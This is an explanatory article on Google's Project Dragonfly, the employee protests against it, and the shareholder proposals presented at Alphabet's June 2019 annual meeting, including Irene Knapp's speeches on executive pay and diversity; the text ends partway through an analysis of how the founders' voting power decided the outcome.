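# Irene Knapp, Project Dragonfly and Alphabet's June 2019 shareholder meeting

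## What was Project Dragonfly, and why did employees take it to a shareholder meeting?

Project Dragonfly was a Google project to build a search engine for mainland China that complied with the Chinese government's censorship rules. Google kept it secret from most of its staff until the press revealed it in August 2018, and employees spent the following months trying to get the company to cancel it, or at least explain it. On 19 June 2019, some of them took the dispute to the annual shareholder meeting of Alphabet, Google's parent company, along with grievances about how Google treated its workers. According to contemporary reports, an employee named Tyler Holsclaw presented the proposal on Dragonfly. Irene Knapp, a Google software engineer, presented a separate proposal on executive pay and diversity.

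### Leaving China and planning to return

Google had run a censored Chinese search engine before. It launched Google.cn in January 2006, reasoning that wider access to information outweighed its discomfort at removing some results. In December 2009 it detected an attack on its systems from China. The attackers stole intellectual property, but Google concluded that one of their main aims was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They seem to have accessed only two accounts, and not the contents of any email. While investigating, Google also found that outsiders had routinely accessed the accounts of dozens of other human rights advocates, probably through phishing or malware.

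In *A new approach to China* (2010), Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, cited these attacks and a year of tightening limits on online speech, and announced that Google would stop censoring its Chinese results. Chinese officials held that self-censorship was a non-negotiable legal requirement, so in March Google began redirecting visitors from Google.cn to an uncensored site in Hong Kong (Google, 2010). Co-founder Sergey Brin described the "key issue" at the time as opposing censorship and speaking up for political dissent. Meyer (2018) recalled his remark in *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine*, when staff began to protest eight years later.

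On 1 August 2018 The Intercept, an American news site, reported from leaked documents that Google was preparing to return to China. Its engineers had built an Android app and demonstrated it to the Chinese government. If officials approved, a finished version could launch in six to nine months. The app would omit from its results any website blocked by the Great Firewall, China's national internet filter. It would return no results for some queries, and the same blacklists would apply to image search, spell-check and suggested searches. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about the work. Google had a clear commercial reason to return, since China had more than 750 million internet users. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said in 2016 that he wanted to serve them.

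Critics worried about what the blacklists would hide. The forbidden terms included the Mandarin for "human rights", "student protest" and "Nobel Prize", according to The Intercept's *Google China Prototype Links Searches to Phone Numbers* (2018). To build the list of banned websites, engineers took queries that people in China had typed into 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned. They checked which sites Google would return for those queries, then used an in-house tool to test whether the Great Firewall blocked each one. They found thousands of sites to filter out.

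Dragonfly also raised worries about surveillance. Prototypes linked each user's searches to their personal phone number, so security agencies that obtained the records could identify who had searched for banned material. Google also planned to run the service as a joint venture with a Chinese company, whose staff would be able to update the blacklist of search terms themselves.

Much of this rested on unnamed sources, but Jack Poulson, a Google research scientist who resigned over the project, supported some of it under his own name. He later wrote in The Intercept that employees searched Google's source code after the story broke and found the link between searches and phone numbers, as well as a blacklist that included "human rights". That is good evidence of what the prototype did, though a launched product might have differed. Pichai publicly defended the project in October 2018 by saying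 that "well over 99 percent" of queries would need no censoring. Poulson thought this missed the point, and it does seem a poor measure of harm, because the searches a censor cares about are a tiny share of all searches anywhere. The figure also doesn't address the link to phone numbers.

### The dispute over the privacy review

Google requires legal, privacy and security staff to review every new product before launch. Insiders flatly disagree about whether the company let them do that job on Dragonfly.

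The case against the company comes mainly from Yonatan Zunger, a 14-year Google veteran assigned to write the project's privacy review in January 2017. In The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project*, he described an ongoing conflict with Scott Beaumont, the head of Google's China operations, who Zunger said wanted the review to be a formality. Zunger recalled that when Beaumont heard the reviewers planned to check whether the system was safe from hackers and whether users would control their own data, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

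Zunger's team wrote a report anyway. They concluded that the Chinese authorities would expect Google to work as part of their system of policing and surveillance, and that Google would find it difficult or impossible to refuse official requests by legal means, or even to tell people how it might use their data. Zunger planned to present this to Pichai and other senior leaders. The meeting was postponed several times, and when it took place in late June 2017, nobody told him or the security team. He believed they were deliberately left out. Three other people who had worked on Dragonfly and were still at Google anonymously backed his account.

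Google (2018) denied excluding its privacy team from Dragonfly. A spokesperson said that the project was exploratory and that the company had consulted many privacy and security engineers. The spokesperson added that full final reviews were "non-negotiable" before any launch, but that Dragonfly had never got far enough to need one. Heather Adkins, Google's director of security and privacy, had worked on Dragonfly and wrote on Twitter that she "saw no sidelining whatsoever", as CNET reported in *Google excluded privacy team from Dragonfly China project, report says*.

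The spokesperson's statement doesn't really answer Zunger's complaint. It promises a final review before launch, but executives could still have excluded reviewers two years earlier, when they were settling the design. Adkins did contradict him directly, and her account carries some weight because she had experience of the same project. A later episode makes Zunger's account slightly more credible. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) reports that members of the privacy team learned only from the press that Dragonfly engineers were harvesting search queries from 265.com, although company procedure called for privacy staff to review that kind of analysis. They confronted the executives in charge, and Google cut off the engineers' access to the data. This account also relies on unnamed sources, and MeriTalk reported that Google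 would neither confirm nor deny it.

### What employees did in 2018

In April 2018, before Dragonfly came to light, thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract to build AI for analysing drone footage. In June, Google announced that it would end its involvement when the contract expired in 2019 (Human Rights Watch, 2018). It also published AI Principles, in which it promised not to build technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights.

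Some of the Maven organisers helped to write the first letter about Dragonfly, which went round inside the company in mid-August. The signatories' central complaint was about ignorance. They wrote that they lacked "the information required to make ethically-informed decisions" about their work and their employment, in a passage that The Intercept (2018) published. Google had carried on with Dragonfly after adopting the AI Principles, so in their view the Principles alone were not enough. They asked for:

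- an ethics review that included rank-and-file employees
- an ombudsperson to oversee it
- a plan for telling staff what they were building
- a set of "ethical test cases" assessing the China plans

These are demands about process. An executive could have granted all four and still launched the search engine.

About 1,400 people signed the letter. *Google employees demand transparency over secret work on censored search engine* (Conger and Wakabayashi, 2018) cites three people familiar with the letter for that number. Many signed anonymously, so outsiders had no list to check. If the figure is right, the signers were between one and two per cent of the workforce, and several times the number of people Google had told about the project.

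Some employees then resigned. Poulson, who said he was one of about five to leave over Dragonfly, gave notice after a company-wide meeting passed without any real answer. He sent his manager and the rest of the company a six-page list of objections. Before he left, he met Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, who argued that the censorship would affect only a small number of queries and compared Chinese surveillance to the secret warrants that American courts issue in spying cases. Poulson had not meant to speak to the press, but he changed his mind after reading an interview in which John Hennessy, the chairman of Alphabet's board, said that forms of censorship exist virtually everywhere.

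Early in November large numbers of staff walked out, chiefly in protest at how Google's leaders had dealt with complaints of sexual harassment. Later that month the employees organising against Dragonfly took their dispute public. They had thought they would get further by negotiating away from the media, but executives kept refusing to answer questions, according to The Intercept's *Hundreds of Google Employees Tell Bosses to Cancel Censored Search* (2018). On 27 November, the day Amnesty International held protests outside Google offices in several countries, eleven employees published an open letter under their own names. More than 240 had signed by early evening, and 445 a day later, including two directors and 36 managers.

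This time the Google employees demanded that the company cancel Dragonfly. They also wanted its leaders to commit to transparency, clear communication and "real accountability", and they wanted a say in decisions this important. They argued that giving the Chinese government access to user data would make Google complicit in human rights abuses, and that after making such concessions to China, Google would struggle to refuse them to other governments. Many had taken their jobs partly because of the stand Google took in 2010. The published list of signatories includes Irene Knapp as a software engineer and Tyler Holsclaw as an "IT Resident".

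Google did not comment on the letter, but repeated that its work on search was exploratory and that it was not close to launching anything in China. Its search chief, however, had privately told staff to aim for a launch between January and April 2019. In October, Pichai had told an audience that the size of the Chinese market obliged Google to "take a long-term view" (Morris, 2018, *Google Employees Revolt Against Censored Search Engine for China*). In December he told Congress that there were no plans to launch "right now", but declined to rule out a later launch. Two people familiar with the project told The Intercept that losing the 265.com data had effectively ended the work, and Google moved several groups of engineers to other markets. At the start of 2019 Dragonfly looked stalled, but Google had not publicly given it up.

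### How a shareholder proposal works

Google's management had largely ignored an employee letter, but it could not as easily ignore a shareholder proposal, which is a request that a shareholder puts to a vote at a company's annual meeting. If the proposal meets the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, the company has to print it and hold the vote.

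In 2019, the SEC's Rule 14a-8 required anyone filing a shareholder proposal to have held at least $2,000 worth of the company's voting stock, or one per cent of it, for at least a year. Proposals were also due months in advance, and Alphabet's deadline for its June 2020 meeting was 1 January. If the calendar was similar the year before, the deadline for the 2019 meeting fell only weeks after the open letter.

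The company then sends every voting shareholder a proxy statement, which lists each item of business and how the board recommends voting on it. Alphabet's *Notice of 2019 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2019) contains thirteen shareholder proposals, numbered 4 to 16. Alphabet printed each one exactly as the filer submitted it, followed by the board's opposing statement. The board recommended a vote against all thirteen.

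The filer or a representative who qualifies under state law must present the proposal at the meeting, or the company need not put it to a vote. An employee can therefore speak on behalf of an investor. This suits both, since the investor has the standing to file, and the employee knows the company from the inside but may own no voting shares. The stock Alphabet sets aside for employee awards under its main plan is Class C, which carries no vote.

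To pass, a proposal needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting, in person or by proxy. The counting rules somewhat favour the board. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and if a shareholder signs and returns a proxy card without marking a choice, the company votes those shares as the board recommends.

Even a majority vote would not have forced Alphabet to act. Under the law of Delaware, where Alphabet is incorporated, the directors manage the company's business, and a resolution ordering them to act might be improper, so filers nearly always phrase their resolutions as requests. Proposal 4, on voting rights, begins "Shareholders request", and its filer added that it was not meant to limit the board's judgment unnecessarily. Proposal 14, on Dragonfly, asked Alphabet to publish an assessment of how censored search in China would affect human rights. Directors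 may decline such a request even if it passes. At many companies they would hesitate to do so, because the same shareholders will vote on their seats a year later. Alphabet's directors had less to fear because, according to the filer of Proposal 4, Brin and his co-founder Larry Page controlled over 51 per cent of the votes.

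## What did Irene Knapp and the other workers say?

Knapp had also spoken at Alphabet's 2018 annual meeting, on 6 June, two months before the press revealed Dragonfly. They presented a proposal to the board and Pichai on behalf of Zevin Asset Management, an investment firm that holds Alphabet stock and describes itself as socially responsible. Zevin wanted Alphabet to tie executive pay partly to diversity. Knapp spoke for the firm and for a group of "concerned employees", according to McGirt (2018), in *Google Employees Demand Action On Diversity*.

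### Knapp's first speech, in June 2018

Some of those employees had helped to draft the proposal. One of them, a privacy engineer named Tariq Yusuf, said they had chosen Zevin because it wanted Alphabet to build in the values the company already claimed to support. Liz Fong-Jones, another long-serving employee, backed the plan because she thought executives respond to money.

They based their case on how little Google's workforce had changed. Over four years, the share of women had risen from 30 to 31 per cent, and the share of underrepresented people of colour from 9 to 10 per cent. Google's top 31 executives in 2016 included four women and one underrepresented person of colour. Meyer (2018) quoted these figures from the proposal in *Google Employees and Investors Joined Forces to Demand More Diversity*.

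Knapp talked mostly about what it was like to work at Google. In August 2017 a Google engineer, James Damore, had circulated a memo arguing that biological differences partly explained why there were fewer women in technology. Google fired him. Someone leaked the internal arguments about the memo, and strangers began to abuse employees who had taken part in them. Knapp told the meeting that harassment and doxxing (publishing someone's personal details so that others can target them) had damaged productivity, and that the personnel department had failed to protect minority staff. She said employees now had to weigh the risk to themselves before they supported a colleague.

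Knapp also said that managers had responded inconsistently to staff who mentored colleagues or did outreach, and had formally reprimanded some of them. According to Knapp, the lack of clear policy and leadership from senior executives had left many people "feeling unsafe and unable to do our work". Knapp linked this to "immediate retention issues", because whole support networks were shutting down out of fear. The longest extract from the speech is in PR Daily's *Google parent faces backlash over rejecting diversity plan* (2018).

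Knapp also made a business argument, citing research by the consultancy McKinsey that companies with more diverse staff were more likely to earn above-average returns. This argument is weaker than the rest of the speech because the research shows a correlation, and successful companies may find it easier to recruit widely. Only an insider could have given the testimony about reprimands and frightened colleagues, which didn't depend on the McKinsey research.

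The board had responded to the proposal in writing before the meeting, saying that Page had taken a salary of $1 a year since 2004 and declined any other pay, so the plan would add little to Alphabet's existing commitments. The proposal's backers replied that it would also cover other senior executives, which seems a sufficient answer. According to a syndicated report on NDTV, no executive responded directly to Knapp at the meeting, but Google's head of personnel, Eileen Naughton, later took a separate question about diversity and said the company had a "stated objective" of improving representation.

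Shareholders voted the proposal down. After the vote, Knapp said, "I very much felt heard by stockholders," WRAL TechWire reported. Zevin had taken the idea to 12 technology companies that year, with mixed results. For example, eBay challenged it, and regulators allowed Apple to leave it off the ballot.

Employees had criticised Google before, and more than 4,000 had reportedly signed a petition against Project Maven. That petition was addressed to management, whereas Knapp was criticising the company by name to its owners, with its chief executive listening. McGirt thought it rare for employees of such a secretive company to be so vocal about its shortcomings, while Meyer thought the novelty was that investors were backing them.

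### The return in 2019

Zevin filed the proposal again for the 2019 meeting. This time Alphabet workers joined the filing itself, according to *Shareholders to Present Slate of Proposals at 6/19 Annual Meeting of Alphabet* (2019), a press release from the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of activist shareholders. Pat Miguel Tomaino, Zevin's director of socially responsible investing, cited the walkout by 20,000 employees the previous autumn and protests in San Jose over Google's effect on communities of colour.

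Knapp presented it again. They said that the "long-term human capital risks" shareholders had heard about a year earlier, meaning the danger that Alphabet would lose the people it depended on, were no longer long-term. Knapp said that nearly everyone they had admired as a thought leader had since left, and that many of these people had written resignation letters citing "the company's betrayal of its stated values". CNBC reported these remarks and NECN republished them.

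This evidence covers only one engineer's circle of colleagues. Press reports of the speech give no names or numbers, and a company with tens of thousands of engineers could lose everyone Knapp admired without its overall turnover changing much. But Jack Poulson's resignation over Dragonfly fits Knapp's description, and some investors had the same worry. Dieter Waizenegger, whose CtW Investment Group filed a different proposal that year, said Alphabet's reputation as an employer had deteriorated substantially. He thought this mattered more at a company that relies heavily on its staff's knowledge.

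CNBC and Roll Call's *Google workers, labor advocates confront parent Alphabet over practices* both report that Knapp presented Proposal 13, on executive pay. Neither connects Knapp with Proposal 14, on Dragonfly, which Holsclaw presented and for which another employee had written an anonymous statement. The available reports don't mention Knapp saying anything about China or human rights at the meeting. Knapp had, however, signed the open letter against Dragonfly seven months earlier. Its signatories wrote that they no longer believed Google would put its values above its profits, which is close to the complaint in the resignation letters. Knapp may well have had Dragonfly partly in mind, but no report says so.

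### What Proposal 13 requested

In Proposal 13, Zevin and its co-filers asked the board's compensation committee to report on whether it would be feasible to build sustainability measures into senior executives' pay. The measures could be used in performance targets or in vesting conditions, the terms an executive must meet before owning awarded shares outright. Shareholders could therefore vote for the proposal without committing Alphabet to change anyone's pay, though news stories tend to describe the proposal as a plan to link pay to diversity.

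The filers defined "sustainability" broadly, as how a company works environmental and social considerations, and their financial effects, into its long-term strategy. They defined "diversity" as gender, racial and ethnic diversity, and specified diversity measures only for senior executives. Under the resolution, the make-up of the wider workforce would therefore have been one of many possible measures.

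Their supporting argument ranged much further. They reported that just over a quarter of Alphabet's top 290 managers in 2017 were women, and that 17 (about 6 per cent) were underrepresented people of colour. They contrasted this with the janitors, cafeteria workers and shuttle drivers who work for Silicon Valley's subcontractors, 58 per cent of whom were Black or Latino and who earned $19,900 a year on average. They blamed Alphabet's property deals for adding to housing costs and displacement in San Jose and Mountain View. They also listed what workers had demanded in the walkout and, by the workers' account, not adequately received:

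- a credible commitment to equal pay and opportunity
- a worker representative on the board
- an end to forced arbitration for everyone, including temporary staff and contractors

The filers noted that Microsoft, Intel and IBM had begun to tie some executive pay to diversity goals. These precedents help their case more than the McKinsey research does, because the proposal was about whether such a policy was feasible, and three large technology companies already had one.

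Alphabet's board replied that the company had long supported sustainability and diversity, and linked to Google's web pages on both. The board no longer mentioned Page's salary. Instead it said that the compensation committee already considered performance against "these types of strategic goals" when it assessed the named executive officers, the top executives whose pay a company must disclose.

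If that was true, then linking pay to diversity was plainly feasible, and the report would have been easy to write. But the board did not say how much weight the committee gave to these goals, or whether missing one had ever reduced an executive's pay. The filers had asked for "clearly-disclosed" links, and the board did not address that part of the request.

### Kapczynski and Collins

The board ended its reply by noting that Google no longer required arbitration for employment disputes. An arbitration clause requires employees to take legal complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Google had dropped the requirement for sexual harassment and assault claims soon after the walkout, and later for employment disputes in general. But Google is only one of Alphabet's companies, and a worker from another one raised that distinction at the meeting.

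Max Kapczynski, who worked at Alphabet's life sciences company Verily, asked why Alphabet had not extended the same right to him, his co-workers and its many contractors. "Are we worth less than other engineers at this company?" he said. *Alphabet Executives Confronted By Frustrated Employees at Shareholder Meeting* (Abril, 2019) reports that he was supporting a separate proposal on unfair employment practices. The Guardian's *Google rejects plans to fight sexual harassment and boost diversity* (2019) describes him as a contractor, but this looks like a mistake, since he called himself an employee and distinguished himself from the contractors.

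Kapczynski told the executives that coming had not been easy. He was an at-will employee, so Alphabet could dismiss him at any time without giving a reason. Two organisers of the walkout, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, had recently said that Google tried to demote them in retaliation.

Marie Collins, a business analyst who had worked at Google for more than six years, had also signed the letter against Dragonfly. She asked the executives about putting an employee on the board, the subject of Waizenegger's proposal. Mercury News' *No to a breakup, no to everything* (2019) quotes a woman from Google, almost certainly Collins, who spoke after that proposal failed. She accused executives of starting to "feign powerlessness" when challenged, even though Google was as big as some countries. She found it disingenuous that managers told staff dramatic action was impossible. She thought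 Google had plenty of power but was using it to solve the wrong problems.

A speaker from Students for a Free Tibet had argued almost the reverse at the same meeting. Presenting a proposal to break up Alphabet, she said the company had become too complex to manage. Collins wanted the existing managers to let workers help. She told them, "We are already organizing with or without you," a remark Abril attributes to an employee named Marie. Collins added that if she no longer had a job there in a year, five others would take her place.

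### Who was there to listen

Page, Alphabet's chief executive, and Brin, its president, did not attend. One shareholder complained that the chief executive was missing "year after year" and called it disgraceful that investors could not address him even once a year.

John Hennessy, the board's chairman, ran the meeting. He introduced three other directors in the room, Pichai, John Doerr and Ram Shriram, and said that a fourth, Ann Mather, was joining by live stream, according to GuruFocus' *Alphabet Inc Annual Shareholders Meeting Transcript* (2019). Shareholders were electing ten directors. The managers present included the chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, and David Drummond, who had written Google's 2010 announcement on China. Pichai had defended Dragonfly in public, but when search in China came up in the question period, Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, said the company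 had no plans to launch it.

### The rally outside

Knapp and several other presenters also joined a rally outside the building. Silicon Valley Rising, a coalition of unions and activist groups, organised it with Google employees, local groups and a union that represents janitors and security guards. The Guardian reported that hundreds of employees protested. Collective Action in Tech, which keeps a record of protests by technology workers, puts the crowd at around 100 employees and community activists. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because a group sympathetic to the protesters had little reason to undercount them.

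Many of the signs were about jobs and housing. The day before, Google had announced it would put $1 billion towards homes in the Bay Area, and Porat spoke about housing investment during the meeting. The organisers handed out a leaflet supporting seven of the 13 shareholder proposals, including requests for an employee director and a report on the gender pay gap.

Knapp told the crowd that Google should have included employees in its discussions from the start, so that they would not need to protest. Knapp told Roll Call that the company should listen especially to employees from marginalised backgrounds, many of whom could have warned Google about its worst disasters and had tried to. This is a different reason for diversity from the one in the McKinsey research. If Knapp was right, Google already employed people who could foresee its problems, but executives ignored them. Hiring more such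 people or introducing a bonus scheme would not fix that unless executives also began to listen to them.

Collins made a similar point to the same reporter. She believed trust between workers and leaders had broken down at least a year earlier. She wanted workers to have a real voice in the company's decisions, including product decisions that affect users. She also wanted this to improve conditions for the temporary staff and contractors whom she said Google treated as second-class citizens. Other employees at the rally thought executives were listening but either did not understand the complaints or did not act on them.

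### Knapp after Google

Knapp, who had worked on Google's advertising privacy team, later left the company and became technology director of Internet Safety Labs, a non-profit that examines the privacy and safety of apps. In March 2025, Internet Safety Labs (2025) released a podcast in which Knapp discussed how data brokers fit into real-time bidding, the automated auctions that decide which advertisement a person sees as a page loads.

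They kept up their labour organising too. Coworker Solidarity Fund's *Worker Funds* lists Knapp as chair of the committee of current and former technology workers that advises the fund on who should receive its stipends. The fund began in 2020. A group of technology workers had asked for something like it in 2019 after they, in the fund's words, "watched and experienced retaliation". The fund's president, Liz Fong-Jones, backed the 2018 proposal and has also left Google.

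In a speaker's biography for USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, Knapp says that working for reform inside the company "left much to be desired", so they turned to non-profit work instead.

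## What did the Dragonfly proposal ask for, and how did Alphabet answer?

Azzad Asset Management, a faith-based investment firm in Virginia, filed Proposal 14 on 17 December 2018, six days after Pichai told Congress there were no plans to launch a search engine in China. Open MIC, a non-profit that organises shareholder campaigns at technology and media companies, developed the proposal with Azzad. Trillium Asset Management and other investors co-filed it. Open MIC's *Shareholders Tell Google to Prioritize Human Rights and Rethink China Search Product* puts the filers' combined assets at over $3 billion, but that figure covers everything they managed, not just their Alphabet shares. Azzad declared only that its holding met the SEC's minimum for filing.

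### What the filers wanted

The shareholders who filed the proposal asked Alphabet to publish a human rights impact assessment "examining the actual and potential impacts of censored Google search in China" by 30 October 2019. Alphabet could keep the cost reasonable and leave out proprietary or legally privileged information. The request was much milder than the demand in the employees' open letter of November 2018, because Alphabet could have published the assessment and still launched the search engine.

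The filers recommended that the assessment refer to the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these, a company should work out whom its activities could harm and how badly, and consult the people at risk. It should then change its plans to prevent or reduce the harm, check whether the changes worked, and report what it did. Google had already accepted a similar duty as a member of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), in which technology companies and human rights groups agree on how to handle government demands for censorship and user data. The filers quoted the commitment to "identify, prevent, evaluate, mitigate and account for" risks to free expression and privacy.

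An assessor of Dragonfly would have had to ask who could obtain the records linking searches to phone numbers, and whether Google could refuse a police request. The filers were especially worried about Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, whom the authorities reportedly already forced to install tracking apps on their phones. Consulting people in that position would have been very difficult, so the assessor would probably have had to rely on exiles and human rights groups.

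The resolution set a deadline for the report but did not say at what stage of a product's development Google should assess its risks. In February 2019, Open MIC wanted Google to assess the risks "before launching" Dragonfly. By the day of the meeting, the filers insisted that Google do this while it was developing a product, "not after", according to Open MIC's *Employees and Shareholders Join Forces at Alphabet Annual Meeting* (2019). They may have become more specific because the board had by then promised to do the work before any launch.

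The timing matters because Google makes many important decisions long before launch. Dragonfly's prototypes already had the phone-number link, and Google had planned the joint venture. An assessor who arrived just before launch could have recommended cancelling the product or rebuilding much of it, but executives would have had strong reasons to refuse. The Guiding Principles advise companies to start as early as possible.

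Azzad also had to persuade investors that Dragonfly concerned them, so its proposal described the project as a legal, reputational and financial risk and quoted David Drummond's 2010 remark that "It is good for our business to push for free expression." Azzad Asset Management addressed its *Shareholder proposal for 2019 annual meeting* (2018) to Drummond because he was also Alphabet's corporate secretary.

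In that letter, Azzad conceded that the Chinese government would track its citizens online with or without Google, but argued that Google's technology could give the government information it could not obtain on its own. This is plausible, but Azzad offered no evidence, and Chinese search companies are subject to the same authorities. The risk of setting a precedent is a stronger argument. Open MIC cited reports that Google was already following the Russian government's instructions to remove websites from its search results there, and noted that India was considering new rules that could also involve Google in censorship.

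### Holsclaw and the anonymous employee

Tyler Holsclaw presented the proposal on behalf of what he called a coalition concerned about censorship and surveillance. He told the meeting that China already used cyber surveillance to "crush dissent, destroy cultural and religious identities", and to jail and torture people. He said Google's technology could give China data it wouldn't otherwise get. NECN carried these remarks, which closely follow Azzad's filing letter.

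Open MIC also released an anonymous statement by another Google employee, who had grown up in China. The employee was a second child, born in breach of the one-child policy, "as evidence of a crime", and the employee's mother had said the government forced her to abort a third. The family later escaped to the United States. At Google, the employee had listened in silence while colleagues debated the ethics of doing business in China, and could not understand how deals with "a brutal regime" were even open to debate.

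The employee's mother used to say that the doctors and bureaucrats who had made their lives impossible obeyed leaders they could never influence and were not cruel tyrants themselves. "They are the future I fear for myself," the employee wrote. The statement ended by asking the board to treat Dragonfly as engineers treat a failure, by writing a postmortem, asking co-workers to review it, and preparing for the next incident.

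This goes further in one respect than Proposal 14, which sought an impact assessment and so left open whether Google should enter the Chinese market. The author was dismayed that anyone considered that an open question. Open MIC said the presenter would read excerpts at the meeting, but press accounts of Holsclaw's speech quote none, so it is unclear how much shareholders heard.

### The board's reply

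The board did not mention Dragonfly by name in its written reply. Alphabet told shareholders that Google had been open about wanting to serve more users in China, that it had no plans to launch Search there, and that nobody was working on such a project because team members had moved to other work. It said Google would conduct "proper human rights due diligence" and confer with its GNI partners before launching any new search product. If Google ever considered returning to the project, it would be transparent and consult widely.

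The board had a reasonable case. If Google had abandoned the product, assessing it would have involved a lot of guesswork about something that might never exist. But Google had a prototype to study and staff who had built it. Abandoning the project also weakened any commercial reason for secrecy.

More seriously, the board promised due diligence but did not promise to publish it, so Google could have assessed a new search engine and kept the findings private without breaking its word. The board also tied due diligence to a launch, so Google could have developed another prototype before doing any. The pledge of transparency, the strongest commitment in the reply, would have applied earlier, but only another leak could have shown outsiders that Google had broken it. The board did not say whether anyone had assessed Dragonfly's effect on human rights, and did not offer to release the report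 by Yonatan Zunger's privacy team.

Alphabet has since described a Human Rights Program that manages due diligence, including impact assessments, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (2025). In June 2025, investors were still asking Alphabet to publish an impact assessment, this time on advertising targeted by AI, according to Schelde's *Alphabet 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders Statement on Proposal Number 12* (2025).

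In 2019 the filers also doubted that work had stopped. According to The Intercept (2018), Pichai told Congress in December 2018 that Google would "engage widely as we make progress". That wording hardly suggests an abandoned project. In March 2019, Google insiders reported about 900 changes to Dragonfly's code between December and February. Google called this "wholly inaccurate speculation", according to TechSpot (2019). The number alone is weak evidence that development continued, since engineers also change code when they maintain or dismantle a project.

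Three days before the meeting, Pichai went somewhat further than the board. He said in CNN's *Google CEO says he wants to reach the next billion users* that Google was not spending time on a Chinese search engine and that an internet free of censorship would be an "important condition" for returning. Taken literally, that condition would rule out anything like Dragonfly, but Pichai did not call it a requirement and declined to discuss hypothetical cases.

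### Proposals 6 and 10

Two other proposals addressed how Alphabet made such decisions. Proposal 6 asked for a permanent board committee of independent directors to review how the company's products might harm society. The filers suggested that the committee consult an outside panel, including ethicists, civil liberties experts and representatives elected by workers. The proposal does not mention China, but such a committee could have examined Dragonfly while Google was building it.

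The board replied that its committees already did this work. It cited their discussions of election interference, content quality and pay equity, and described a formal structure, which included human rights specialists, for reviewing new projects. None of its examples concerned China, so shareholders could not tell whether any of these groups had reviewed Dragonfly.

Proposal 10 did cite Dragonfly. SumOfUs, a consumer campaign group, wanted independent directors to study alternatives to Alphabet's structure, including selling assets or merging its two classes of voting shares. Sonamtso, the speaker from Students for a Free Tibet, urged Alphabet to sell some assets before antitrust regulators forced it to (Dave, 2019, *Activists urge Google to break up before it's forced to*). The board answered that it regularly considered strategic alternatives and did not favour any particular size of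 company.

Dragonfly was one of many complaints, and it gives little support to a break-up, because a separate Google would have had the same commercial reasons to enter China. Merging the share classes is more relevant, because it would have given outside investors more power over executives who wanted to return there.

SumOfUs seems to have changed its mind about whether Google was still developing Dragonfly. In the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility's press release of 17 June, SumOfUs adviser Lisa Lindsley said she believed it was. A day later, in SumOfUs' *Alphabet shareholders to vote on breaking up company* (2019), the group's campaign manager said Google finally appeared to have dropped the search engine, though without consulting the communities affected. Pichai's interview probably explains the difference. Sonamtso objected that Pichai had talked about censorship and ignored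 surveillance.

### The 2008 precedent

Shareholders had confronted Google over Chinese censorship long before Dragonfly. In 2007 and 2008, when Google ran the censored Google.cn, New York City's public pension funds sponsored a proposal on internet freedom. Amnesty International backed it, and Tony Cruz presented it in 2008 on behalf of the funds and Amnesty.

Unlike Proposal 14, which asked for a report, that proposal asked for rules. It would have barred Google from storing identifiable user data in countries whose human rights policies could harm its customers, according to BetaNews' *Google advises shareholders again to vote down anti-censorship proposal*. InternetNews' *Google’s Schmidt* quotes the proposal's call for Google to "exhaust all possible remedies and appeals" when governments demanded censorship.

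Google's board opposed the proposal both times. The New York City Comptroller reported in *The 2008 Shareholder Proposal Programs Of the New York City Pension Funds* (2008) that support rose from 3.8 per cent in 2007 to 8 per cent in 2008, while a proposal on the same subject won 32.4 per cent at Cisco. Brin abstained on this proposal and on a second one about human rights. He said he "agreed with the spirit of these proposals" but did not fully support them as written (Gohring, *Google grilled on human rights*, 2008). Google stopped censoring its Chinese results in 2010, but the reasons it gave had nothing to do with shareholders.

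### Google says it has terminated Dragonfly

On 16 July 2019, four weeks after Alphabet's meeting, Google's head of public policy, Karan Bhatia, testified to a Senate subcommittee about alleged political bias in search. *Testimony of Karan Bhatia* (Bhatia, 2019), his prepared remarks, did not mention Dragonfly. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether Google had abandoned the project, and Bhatia replied, "Yes, we have terminated that," according to the transcript in *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2019).

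Google had not used the word "terminated" in public before, but a spokesperson said it did not reflect a new development. The spokesperson pointed to a March statement that there were no plans to launch and no work under way, which is almost exactly what the board told shareholders in April. BuzzFeed News' *A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has “Terminated”* reports that the spokesperson repeated the March statement when asked whether Google was ruling out a censored search app in future.

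If Google's account is accurate, it had stopped the work at least three months before Holsclaw spoke, so the meeting cannot have caused the decision. Joe Westby, a researcher at Amnesty International, gave much of the credit to hundreds of Google employees, more than 70 human rights organisations and thousands of other campaigners. He did not mention the shareholder proposal. He welcomed the clearest confirmation yet that Google had abandoned Dragonfly, but said it still refused to rule out similar work. He wanted Pichai to promise that Google would never take part in a project in China that undermined human rights.

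## Did the founders' votes defeat the proposals?

Larry Page and Sergey Brin alone had enough votes to defeat every shareholder proposal at the 2019 meeting. CRN's *Google Shareholders Reject Proposal To Break Up Company* described the thirteen printed proposals as "destined to fail". The official count suggests that three of the thirteen would have passed if every voting share had carried one vote. The Dragonfly proposal wasn't one of them, because most of the outside votes were also against it.

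### Who held the votes

Alphabet has three kinds of share. A Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share carries ten and a Class C share carries none. On 22 April 2019, the date that fixed who could vote at the meeting, there were 299,436,023 Class A shares and 46,544,284 Class B shares. The total number of votes was therefore:

299,436,023 + (10 × 46,544,284) = 764,878,863

Class B shares made up 13 per cent of the voting shares but carried 61 per cent of the votes. Page held 26.1 per cent of all votes and Brin 25.2 per cent, according to Alphabet. The insiders, meaning Alphabet's fourteen directors and executive officers, including the founders, together held 58.0 per cent. The largest holder among them after the founders was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with 5.3 per cent.

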